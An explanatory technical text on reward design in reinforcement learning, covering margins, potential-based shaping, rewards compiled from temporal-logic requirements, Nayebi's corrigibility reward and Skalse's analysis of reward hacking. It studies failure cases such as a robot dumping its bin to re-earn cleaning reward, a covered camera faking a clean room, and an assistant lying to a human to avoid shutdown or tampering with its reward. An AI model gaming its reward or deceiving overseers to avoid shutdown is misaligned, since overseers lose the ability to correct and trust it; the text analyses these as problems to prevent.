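The intended policy isn't optimal, even though no neighbour earns more reward. The two small bidders in the spectrum auction exploited the same kind of gap, since neither could gain by lying unless the other lied too. The one-step test does find the problem, because it checks the attic whether or not the robot would go there.

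Thirty tests are few, but the number of tests grows with the number of states. A house with 30 rooms, each clean or dirty, has more than a billion states, even before counting the robot's position. For a task of that size, the proof is still a calculation, but nobody can do it by listing the states.

### What a margin protects against

In the table, the repaired reward puts the intended action ahead of dumping by 1. A lead like this helps when the agent or the designer makes small mistakes. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) works out which mistakes it protects against. In the paper's model, the agent already has a reward function, and the designer adds bonuses in certain states, up to a fixed budget. One application is network security, where a defender sets up fake machines to attract an intruder.

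In one example, the agent can head for a goal with a reward of 3 or a goal with a reward of 2, and the designer wants it to pass a spot on the way to the lesser goal. If she can add only 1 in reward, the best she can do is place all of it on that spot. Both routes then yield 3, and whether the agent takes the one she wants depends on how it breaks the tie. If she can place 1.5 there, her route yields 3.5 and the agent will choose it, even if it undervalues the bonus by less than 0.5.

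A margin also helps with an agent that doesn't quite maximise. Wu and colleagues consider an agent that chooses worse options with a probability that shrinks as the loss grows. A number $\tau$ measures how erratic it is, with $\tau=0$ for a perfect maximiser. Let $b$ be the gap between the agent's best total and the total of its best suboptimal deterministic policy. When the bonuses leave some margin, the designer still gets at least the fraction

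$$1-\frac{2\tau\ln|A|}{b(1-\gamma)}$$

of the payoff she would get from a perfect maximiser. With three actions, a gap of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees 78% when $\tau=0.01$. When $\tau=0.05$ the expression is negative and guarantees nothing.

Small errors in the physics are tolerable as well. Komanduru and Honorio consider a designer who estimates the transition probabilities from observations and computes a reward function from the estimates. They scale each reward function so that its absolute values add up to 1, and assume that some reward function scaled this way makes every entry of the matrix formula at least $\beta$ for every alternative action. If the estimation errors change each entry of $(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$ by at most $\beta/2$, the computed reward function also makes the intended policy optimal under the true probabilities. The number of observations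 that guarantees this grows with $1/\beta^2$, so halving $\beta$ quadruples it.

A margin offers no such protection against a missing action, since it only measures the lead over the listed alternatives. Wu and colleagues keep the actions and the transition model fixed throughout. Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot, before she learns about dumping, multiplies her original reward by 100. Cleaning the dirty room now beats waiting by 10 instead of 0.1, but the gain from a single dump also rises from 0.9 to 90.

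Some ties are impossible to remove. Wu and colleagues describe a grid in which two routes pass through the same rewards in the same number of steps, so no bonus can separate them. The designer doesn't mind which route the agent takes, just as the owner of the cleaning robot doesn't mind if it goes over a clean floor again.

### Behaviours that no reward can single out

A designer who wants one particular deterministic policy can nearly always make it optimal by rewarding the robot for taking the right action in each state. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, in their setting, changing the rewards can make any target policy optimal by any margin. Difficulties arise when several policies would be acceptable.

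Suppose a robot alternates between a kitchen and a bedroom and can either vacuum or mop in each. Its owner wants it to vacuum one room and mop the other, and doesn't care which is which, so two policies are acceptable. Abel and colleagues show that no reward function makes exactly these two policies optimal. If both are optimal, then vacuuming and mopping are both optimal choices in each room, so vacuuming both rooms is also optimal, and so is mopping both.

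Each policy's total is its reward in the kitchen plus its reward in the bedroom. The two acceptable policies together contain each action in each room once, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same combined total. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones, even if one acceptable policy is allowed to score higher than the other.

These results concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition for such a reward to make a set of policies optimal and all others suboptimal. The set must consist of all policies that choose only from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. The cleaning robot meets this condition, with "clean" allowed in the dirty room and "clean" or "wait" in the clean one. The vacuuming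 and mopping task does not, because the right action in one room depends on what the robot does in the other. If the state recorded what the robot did in the last room, the designer could reward it for doing the other job next.

The same condition rules out any reward that makes a randomised policy the only optimal one. Rock, paper, scissors is an MDP with fixed physics when the opponent doesn't adapt. In that case, if playing each move a third of the time is optimal, then each move is an optimal choice, so always playing rock is optimal too.

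A designer can compute whether her set of acceptable policies has a suitable reward. A policy's total reward is a sum of individual rewards, each weighted by its discounted number of visits, so comparing two policies gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Abel and colleagues' algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It finds the reward with the largest gap between the two groups, and if that gap is zero, no suitable reward exists.

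They ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

### Allowing everything except certain actions

The algorithm needs a list of every acceptable policy. It is often easier to list the forbidden actions and accept every policy that avoids them, but this can leave an enormous number of acceptable policies, such as $2^{100}$ when there are 100 states with two allowed actions in each.

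*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies this version of the problem. The designer starts with an existing reward function and a list of admissible actions for each state. She wants to change the rewards as little as possible while ensuring that every deterministic policy within $\epsilon$ of the highest total reward takes only admissible actions in the states it visits. A suitable reward function exists whenever an admissible policy does, because she can choose one such policy and give its actions large enough rewards.

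Banihashem and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Approximating the smallest change to within a factor slightly below the square root of the number of state-action pairs is also NP-hard. In the setting of Rakhsha and colleagues, the smallest change is easy to compute when the attacker has a single target policy, but here the designer must also decide which of the many admissible policies to favour.

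The hardness matters most to a designer who has a reason to stay close to the old rewards, such as having to pay any bonuses herself. If she is free to write a reward from scratch, she can settle for one admissible policy.

The problem also becomes easy if actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. Suppose a forbidden shortcut has a reward of 5, the only admissible action has a reward of 3, and she wants the admissible action to lead by 0.2. The smallest change raises the admissible action's reward to 4.1 and lowers the shortcut's to 3.9. When actions do affect the next state, changing a reward in one state also changes the value of going there, so she can no longer treat the states separately.

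## Reward designs with proofs for whole classes of environments

The tests so far all need the transition model of one known environment, but some reward designs come with proofs that hold for many transition models. Potential-based shaping adds hints to a reward without changing which policies are optimal. Other designs compile the reward from a written requirement, or give obedience more weight than the task.

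### A bicycle that rode in circles

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. An agent rewarded only on arrival gets little guidance along the way, so they also rewarded it for driving towards the goal, but they did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned the bonus on one part of each circle and lost nothing on the rest. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a similar example in which a soccer agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

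A simplified version, used to teach *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, has four positions in a row, with the goal after the last one. Each step between positions earns a reward of $-1$, the final step into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Riding straight to the goal earns $-3+100=97$. If each step forward between positions also earns a bonus of 3, the direct ride earns 106, but riding back one position and forward again adds $-1+2=1$. The agent can therefore always earn more by repeating this loop once more before it finishes.

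Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy is to charge the agent for moving away exactly what it earned for moving closer. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

In the example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9. Stepping back now earns $-4$ and returning earns $2$, so going back and forth earns $-4+2=-2$, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

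The factor $\gamma$ makes this work with discounting too. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, home has a potential of 0 and the hall has a potential of 10. Walking from home to the hall gives a shaping reward of 9. Walking back on the next step gives $-10$, which is discounted to $-9$, so the round trip adds up to 0. A round trip that starts in the hall adds up to $-1.9$, but so does standing still there for two steps, because each of those steps gives $-1$ before discounting.

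### Why the optimal policy stays the same

Write $Q(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets:

$$Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb E\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\big].$$

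This is the original equation with the shaped reward $R+F$ in place of $R$ and with $Q-\Phi$ in place of $Q$. With discounting, the equation has only one solution, so the values under the shaped reward are

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best by the same margin. The same identity holds for the value of any fixed policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies.

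The derivation works for any transition model, base reward and list of actions, so the theorem holds for every environment with those states and for every choice of $\Phi$. It still holds if the robot has an action the designer never listed, because $F$ depends only on where the robot was and where it ends up.

However, the theorem only guarantees that the shaped reward and the base reward have the same optimal policies. If the base reward favours the wrong behaviour, so does the shaped one. Take the cleaning robot that earns 1 for each time it cleans a dirty room and can dump its bin. The designer tries to discourage dumping by giving the clean room a potential of 5 and the dirty room a potential of 0. Dumping now costs 5, which looks like a stiff penalty. But cleaning now earns $1+0.9\times5=5.5$, so the robot gets the money back a step later. Starting from a dirty room, the loop of cleaning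 and dumping is worth

$$\frac{5.5-0.9\times5}{1-0.81}\approx5.26,$$

and cleaning once and then waiting is worth 1. Both values are the same as before she added the potentials.

Designers use shaping to speed up learning. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, because the best action then has a value of zero everywhere and all worse actions have negative values. Designers don't know these values, so they use estimates. For a grid in which a move succeeds 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, Ng, Harada and Russell estimated a state's value as minus its distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, when the learner stores a separate value for each state, shaping is equivalent to initializing those values to $\Phi$. A bad potential then gives the learner bad initial values, which it can correct with experience.

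### What other bonuses can do

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: if a bonus $F$ doesn't have the potential-based form, adding it changes the optimal policy for some transition model and base reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that potential-based shaping is the only safe choice for a designer who assumes nothing about the rewards and transitions.

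Despite the converse, other bonuses can be harmless in some environments. Suppose the cleaning robot cannot dump, and the designer gives it a reward of 0.05 for each step it waits in a dirty room. If cleaning always works, cleaning at once is worth 1 and waiting forever is worth 0.5, so the robot still cleans. If each attempt at cleaning succeeds with probability 0.01, cleaning is worth about 0.09, so the robot is better off waiting forever. The designer therefore needs to know something about the physics before she can call this bonus safe.

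Designers sometimes want to change the optimal policy. For instance, the penalty for dumping that repairs the cleaning robot's reward isn't potential-based.

### Where an episode ends

Many tasks stop after a while. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total shaped return of a run that ends in state $s_N$ after $N$ steps:

$$G'=G+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

All the potentials between the first and last cancel. The agent can't change its starting state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't affect which behaviour is optimal. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, discounting shrinks the last term to zero. But in a task that ends, the last term remains, and the agent can increase its return by stopping in a state with high potential.

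Suppose a robot can end its run at the charger, which earns 1 and has a potential of 0, or in the doorway, which earns nothing and has a potential of 5. If it starts one step from both in a state with a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1 for the charger and 4.5 for the doorway. Grześ showed in 2017 that potentials at final states can change the optimal policy in this way, and proposed setting them all to zero. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that the potential must be zero on the last step of the episode, but the same state may keep its ordinary potential at other times. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when an algorithm learns the potential from data, the designer must impose this condition, because learning doesn't guarantee it.

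The corrected rewards can look strange. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), a robot has to deliver coffee, and breaking a decoration ends the episode. With the potentials set to zero at the end, the robot receives 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking one. But shaping also gives it 0.09 or 0.1 for each step on which it makes no progress, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the discounted sum of those rewards is the same 0.9 or 1.0. Breaking a decoration is therefore worth as much as doing nothing forever, as it was under the base reward, where both earned zero.

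When the only reward is for reaching a goal, setting final potentials to zero gives every failed episode from the same starting state the same return, however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps final potentials nonzero, giving up the guarantee to speed up learning.

### Rewards compiled from a written requirement

Potential-based shaping assumes that the designer already has a good base reward. Sometimes she can more easily state a requirement, such as "never go near the stairs" or "visit every room again and again". She can write such requirements as formulas in a formal language called linear temporal logic (LTL). To find the policy most likely to satisfy a formula, she uses a program that translates it into a reward for an ordinary learning algorithm. The translation is *faithful* if every policy that maximises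 the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

Rewarding the robot each time it makes progress is not faithful. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies. The first always makes progress once every ten steps. The second has a 0.5 probability of making progress on every step and a 0.5 probability of never making any. If the requirement is to keep making progress forever, the first policy is certain to satisfy it and the second has only a 0.5 probability of doing so. But a reward of 1 for each bit of progress gives the policies long-run averages of 0.1 and 0.5, so the robot prefers the worse one.

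A scheme published in 2014 had a subtler fault. It could split a requirement such as "settle in room A or settle in room B" into separate rewards, one for each room. In Hahn and colleagues' counterexample, a robot moves from the start cell to A or B with equal probability and can then stay there, so it can satisfy the requirement with certainty. A robot rewarded only in A will leave B and try again, but half of those moves take it into a forbidden cell, so it satisfies the requirement with probability 2/3. The reward for B has the same problem.

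Hahn and colleagues' own construction has three steps.

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads what happens and keeps track of how far the requirement has got. Add its state to the state of the MDP.
2. Mark the automaton's accepting transitions. A run that takes accepting transitions infinitely often satisfies the formula.
3. On each accepting transition, end the run with a small probability $1-\zeta$ by moving to an extra state, the only one that pays a reward.

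The agent now maximises its probability of reaching the extra state. A run that would take accepting transitions forever is certain to reach it, because it gets infinitely many chances. It will probably be missed by a run that would take only a few accepting transitions before failing. The reward therefore overstates a policy's chance of success, by at most $1-\zeta$ times the average number of accepting transitions the policy takes before its long-run outcome is settled.

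Suppose a delivery robot must keep visiting a depot forever. On the north route, it has a 10% chance of breaking down before its first visit, and otherwise it never breaks down. On the south route, it makes ten visits and then has a 20% chance of breaking down for good. The north route is better because the robot has a 0.9 probability of visiting forever, compared with 0.8 on the south route. If $\zeta=0.9$, the robot has a 65% chance of reaching the extra state during the ten visits on the south route, so that route scores $0.8+0.2\times0.65=0.93$, which is higher than the north route's 0.9. If $\zeta=0.99$, the south route scores only 0.82, so the north route ranks first.

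The theorem covers every finite MDP. Let $\delta$ be the gap in success probability between the best policies and the next best, and let $f$ be the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a policy's fate is settled. The reward is faithful whenever

$$(1-\zeta)\,f<\delta .$$

For the delivery robot, $\delta=0.1$ and $f=10$, so any $\zeta$ above 0.99 is safe. But $\delta$ and $f$ depend on the transition probabilities. If the breakdown came after 1,000 visits instead of ten, $\zeta=0.99$ would give the south route a score of almost 1. Hahn and colleagues proved that a suitable $\zeta$ exists for each environment, but the value can differ between environments.

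However, if some policy can satisfy the requirement with certainty, every $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 works. Even then, a learning algorithm may need a high $\zeta$. In one experiment, the agent chose between two paths. One was full of accepting transitions but ended in failure, while the other had none at first but ended in success. For small $\zeta$, the algorithm rated the two paths equally after 20,000 episodes, and the resulting mixed policy succeeded half the time. For large enough $\zeta$, the algorithm chose the successful path.

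A reward that arrives only when a run ends also makes learning slow. *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, a later paper by Hahn, Perez and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition until the run ends. This multiplies every policy's score by $1/(1-\zeta)$, so the ranking stays the same. *Mungojerrie* (2021) describes a software tool for trying such schemes, and warns that one of the included schemes may select suboptimal policies.

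A reward can be faithful to its formula even if the formula doesn't express what the designer wants. "The room is clean again and again" holds for the robot that cleans once and waits, but also for the robot that dumps its bin and cleans up forever. "From some point on, the room is always clean" rules out the second robot. Both formulas also depend on accurate labels. If the "clean" label comes from a camera, a cloth over the camera can still make a dirty room count as clean.

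### What unknown probabilities rule out

A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities wants one reward that works for all of them. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that discounted rewards can't always provide this, even for a requirement as simple as "eventually reach the goal". For some sets of states and actions, every choice of reward and discount factor leads to the wrong policy under some transition probabilities.

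The proof relies on discounted rewards shrinking with time. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching the goal, with $\gamma=0.9$. A shortcut gets it there on the next step with probability 0.8 and otherwise strands it. A slow route gets it there on each step with probability $q$, and the robot can keep trying until it succeeds. The slow route is better for every $q$ above zero, because it eventually reaches the goal with certainty. Its discounted value is about 0.91 when $q=0.5$, which beats the shortcut's 0.8. When $q=0.1$, its value falls to about 0.53 and the robot takes the shortcut. A discount factor closer to 1 lowers the threshold for $q$ below which the robot takes the shortcut, but doesn't remove it. The theorem also covers rewards that depend on the whole history.

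Long-run average rewards avoid this problem. If the robot earns 1 on every step after it has reached the goal, its average reward equals its probability of ever getting there, however long it takes. Alur and colleagues asked whether average rewards could handle every LTL formula in this way, without knowledge of the probabilities.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proved that these objectives can be translated into long-run average rewards, provided the reward has a finite memory. Any policy that is optimal for the reward is then also optimal for the objective. The paper shows why memory is necessary with the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Any policy that does this eventually stays away forever. If the reward depends only on the current transition, the car's long-run average is therefore the same as if it had never visited,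 and the reward can't distinguish the two. A reward that counts visits can be given only when the count is exactly one.

This translation gives one reward that works for all transition probabilities, which Hahn and colleagues' scheme couldn't guarantee. The designer still has to supply the states, actions and labels. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds an optimal policy in the limit, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

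That drawback is unavoidable. Alur and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn safety requirements with a guarantee that depends only on the size of the problem and the desired accuracy. Suppose a robot must choose between two machines and run one of them forever. One is safe, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident on each step, so it is certain to have one eventually. But if the robot tests the dangerous machine for 10,000 steps, it has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The accident rate could be low enough for the test to miss, however many steps the designer chooses in advance.

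*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), written at the same time, shows that this result applies to every LTL formula except those whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps, such as "no accident in the first 1,000 steps". Weaker guarantees are available for some of the other formulas. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is guaranteed to converge for requirements that no early mistake can rule out, in unknown environments where the agent can always get from any state to any other.

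### Putting obedience ahead of the task

A designer may also want a guarantee that holds for any task, such as a guarantee that the agent is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. According to Soares and colleagues (2015), a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the off switch, doesn't try to get itself switched off, builds only agents that also obey, and otherwise pursues its task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes a reward that makes this behaviour optimal. The theorems here are from the July 2025 version of the paper, which Nayebi revised that November.

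The basic theorem is about a one-round game. An assistant can wait for a human's approval, act without it, or switch itself off. It can also send the human a message. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. Neither needs to know the true state of the world. The assistant's reward is a weighted sum of five terms.

| Term | What it pays | Range | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
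| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | −1 or 1 | 10 |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | 7 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | −1 or 1 | 6 |
| Low impact | A penalty for changing how well the assistant could pursue various other goals | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| Task | The ordinary reward for the task | $-B$ to $B$ | 1 |

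The example weights assume that $B=1$ and that the smallest possible impact penalty, $c$, is 0.5. In general, the weights $\alpha_1>\alpha_2>\dots>\alpha_5>0$ must satisfy

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\tfrac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5 .$$

These gaps are large enough that no gain on the lower terms can make up for a loss on a higher one. If the assistant waits but everything else goes as badly as possible, it earns $10-6-5-1=-2$. If it acts without approval and everything else goes as well as possible, it earns $-10+6+1=-3$. So waiting is always better. The same kind of comparison shows that telling the truth beats lying among policies that wait, and that a harmless message beats one with side effects among policies that wait and tell the truth. The task reward affects only the choice among policies that meet all three conditions.

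Even the worst result of waiting beats the best result of acting, which is a stronger property than the dominance of honest bidding in a second-price auction. The assistant therefore doesn't need to predict the human. The theorem holds for any human behaviour, any pattern of information and any task whose reward stays within the bound $B$.

Nayebi shows with a simple example that obedience doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If doing the task is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the human approves everything, the obedient assistant does the task, even though that is more harmful. To guarantee that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that the human switches the assistant off whenever acting looks worse than stopping, and that stopping does no harm on average.

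The guarantee survives small errors in the reward terms. With the example weights, the intended behaviour leads by at least 1 for waiting, 5 for telling the truth and 0.5 for avoiding side effects. The probability of any violation is at most $1/1+1/5+1/0.5=3.2$ times a combined measure of error, so an error of 0.01 allows a failure rate of up to 3.2%. Nayebi's abstract describes the allowed error as mean-squared, but the theorem requires a bound on the error in every possible history. This much stronger condition matters because an agent that maximises a learned reward may seek out the rare cases where the reward is most wrong.

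Nayebi presents the five terms as a way around an impossibility result, which says that no single reward makes an agent corrigible in every environment with an off switch, catastrophic states that give a positive reward, and an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest genuine one. The agent will take that action because no other yields as much reward. But the weighted sum of the five terms is also a single reward. The theorem avoids the impossibility because its game has no action that replaces rewards. It therefore shows that the task can't give the assistant a reason to disobey, but it doesn't show that the assistant would refuse to tamper with its reward.

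### Why the guarantee weakens over many rounds

In a longer game, the assistant can give up reward now to gain more later. Suppose the human is about to switch it off, a lie would change the human's mind, and the safety terms give no reward after shutdown. With the example weights, lying reduces the assistant's reward by 12 once. If it keeps running, it can then earn 16 per round for waiting and telling the truth, which is worth 144 when $\gamma=0.9$. The assistant would therefore lie to keep receiving that reward.

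Nayebi's theorem for many rounds rules this out by requiring each of the three leads to be larger than

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5).$$

With the example weights and $\gamma=0.9$, this comes to 522, while the leads are 1, 5 and 0.5. Nayebi acknowledges that larger weights can't meet the condition once $\gamma$ reaches 1/2 and suggests clipping the rewards in that case, but doesn't show how this would lower the bound without also lowering the leads. In fact, no weights work unless $\gamma$ is below 1/9, because the lead for avoiding side effects is always less than $\alpha_4$, while the four safety weights add up to more than $4\alpha_4$. With such a discount factor, the assistant barely plans ahead, since a reward two steps away counts for little more than 1% of its value.

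The guarantee that people benefit is weaker still. It requires the expected task reward in every safe round to be at least $B$, the highest possible reward, and even then the formula has no margin for error.

### Checking an agent that someone has altered

All these theorems concern an agent that still has the reward its designer gave it. Holtman earlier proved, in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), that a different safety layer keeps an agent corrigible in a large set of "non-hostile universes". He noted that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break it.

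Nayebi asks whether an inspector could at least examine an altered agent and determine whether it will ever misbehave. No algorithm can do this for every agent and every environment. To see why, suppose we build an agent that runs some computer program and misbehaves only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could determine whether this agent will ever misbehave could also determine whether the program will finish, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

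This result rules out a single safety test that works on every agent. It is still possible to prove that a particular agent is safe, and the one-round theorem proves this for a whole family of agents. A designer who wants a provably safe agent therefore has to build it in a form that a proof can handle.

Nayebi also proposes a check that covers only a fixed number of steps. The inspector simulates the agent many times and estimates how often it misbehaves, with some added noise to protect private data. The agent passes if its estimated rate is below one in four, so an agent that misbehaves in one run out of 100 would almost certainly pass. A stricter threshold would catch that agent, but no fixed number of simulations can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. The procedure therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that it efficiently identifies the agents whose probability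 of misbehaving within those steps is exactly zero.

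## Why the set of allowed policies decides whether a proxy is safe

The proofs so far show that the intended policy ranks first under the reward. They guarantee nothing about an agent that settles on a lower-ranked policy, even the second-best. A more cautious designer could require that no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. An agent that increased its proxy reward would then not reduce the true reward, even if it stopped before reaching the best policy.

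Skalse and colleagues call this condition unhackability. It is always defined relative to a particular set of policies. It allows ties, so one reward may rank two policies differently when the other ranks them equally.

Two kinds of pair meet the condition for uninteresting reasons. A reward function is *trivial* on a set of policies if it gives every policy in the set the same value, so it can't rank any of them in the wrong order. Two reward functions are *equivalent* if they put the policies in the same order, ties included. A trivial proxy gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another, and to write an equivalent one the designer has to capture the entire true ranking. She would like a simpler reward that may tie policies the true reward ranks differently but never reverses their order.

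### Three rooms and eight policies

The robot from the first section chooses which of three rooms to clean. Its owner values each room at 1, so the true reward for the attic, bedroom and kitchen is (1, 1, 1). One designer forgets the kitchen and writes the proxy (1, 1, 0). Another rewards only the attic, with the proxy (1, 0, 0).

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy (1, 1, 0) | Proxy (1, 0, 0) |
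|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Two | 2 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| Three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Under (1, 1, 0), the lowest proxy reward in each row is at least as high as the highest in the row above. Cleaning more rooms therefore never earns less, so the pair is unhackable. Under (1, 0, 0), cleaning only the attic earns 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0, but the owner values cleaning the attic at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 2, so this pair is hackable.

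An unhackable proxy can still be a poor one. A robot with the proxy (1, 1, 0) gets the maximum reward of 2 by cleaning the attic and bedroom, whether or not it cleans the kitchen.

A designer can also simplify by giving every room the same reward when the rooms differ in value. If the true reward is (1, 1.5, 2), the proxy (1, 1, 1) is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the pair is hackable, because the kitchen alone has a higher true reward than the attic and bedroom together but a lower proxy reward.

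Skalse and colleagues suggest that a designer can safely leave things out of a proxy if they matter less in total than any single thing she keeps. This works when the rooms she keeps are worth the same, but it can fail when they aren't. Suppose the true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 0.9 for the kitchen, and the proxy omits only the kitchen. The proxy reward is 1.5 for cleaning the bedroom and 1 for cleaning both the attic and kitchen, but the true rewards are 1.5 and 1.9. The reliable test is to compare every pair of room combinations.

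### What a roll of the dice changes

The proxy (1, 1, 0) passed that test for eight policies, but it fails if the robot can randomise. One robot always cleans only the kitchen. Another rolls a die, cleans the whole house on a six and otherwise does nothing. The second robot has a higher average proxy reward than the first (2/6 against 0) but a lower average true reward (0.5 against 1). The pair of reward functions is therefore hackable, although the functions and the house have not changed.

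A similar comparison works in any environment if policies can remember the past. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. A mixture follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy has the same value as the mixture with $\lambda=\alpha$ under the first reward, and the mixture with $\lambda=\beta$ under the second. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them has a higher value than the policy under one reward and a lower value under the other, which contradicts unhackability. So $\alpha=\beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards are equivalent because both rank policies by this number.

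For the robot that cleans only the kitchen, $\alpha$ is 1/3 under the true reward and $\beta$ is 0 under the proxy. The die gives the value halfway between them, 1/6.

Using the mixture means picking one policy at the start and sticking to it, which takes memory. In a corridor, for example, a policy that depends only on the current state can toss a coin at every step, but it can't toss a coin once and then walk left or right for good. Skalse and colleagues needed another argument for policies of this kind.

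### Linear returns and Theorem 1

That argument relies on the fact, already used to compare whole policies, that a policy's return is the sum of the individual rewards weighted by discounted visit counts:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}F^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a),\qquad F^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

$F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. We can therefore treat a policy as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts. A reward function gives each coordinate a weight, so return is linear in the visit counts. The room-cleaning robot's policies need only three coordinates, which are the probabilities of cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. The eight deterministic policies are the corners of a cube, and the randomised policies fill the rest of it.

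Linearity rules out a useful simplification. In a later summary of the paper, also called *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse points out that functions in general can simplify one another. The function tanh rises everywhere, while ReLU is flat below zero and rises above it, so ReLU gives equal values to some inputs that tanh ranks differently but never reverses tanh's ranking. A linear function can't be flat in one region and rise in another, because if moving in some direction doesn't change its value in one place, it doesn't change it anywhere.

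Theorem 1 applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial must be equivalent. The proof shows that two policies that tie under the first reward also tie under the second.

1. Make a small copy of the pair inside the open set. The two copies differ in the same direction as the originals, but by much less, so by linearity they also tie under the first reward. Such copies exist because, in an open set, small changes to the action probabilities can produce every small change in visit counts that the physics allows.
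2. Look at all the points that tie with one of the copies. Under each reward they form a flat surface. If the two surfaces crossed at an angle, some nearby policy would be better under one reward and worse under the other, and the pair would be hackable. The surfaces must therefore coincide, so the copies also tie under the second reward.
3. Scale back up. By linearity, the originals tie under the second reward too.

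The two rewards therefore have the same ties, and since they never rank policies in opposite orders, they have the same ranking.

When the surfaces cross in the cube, a change in policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If a robot that cleans each room half the time starts cleaning the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 20 points less often, the proxy (1, 1, 0) rises from 1 to 1.1 and the true reward falls from 1.5 to 1.4. Only proxies that give the same positive reward for every room avoid this. In a general MDP, the designer can also add potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the ranking of policies.

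The theorem holds for any transition model, so it applies however favourable the environment's dynamics are. Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, is a proxy for everything its designer cares about, and that the two are hackable unless the reward encodes all of it.

### Looking only at good policies

Theorem 1 still applies if a designer looks only at policies within any fixed distance $\varepsilon>0$ of the optimum, because these policies also contain an open set. A designer might look only at these because a competent learner won't end up with policies that earn little proxy reward, so a few wrong comparisons between those might not matter.

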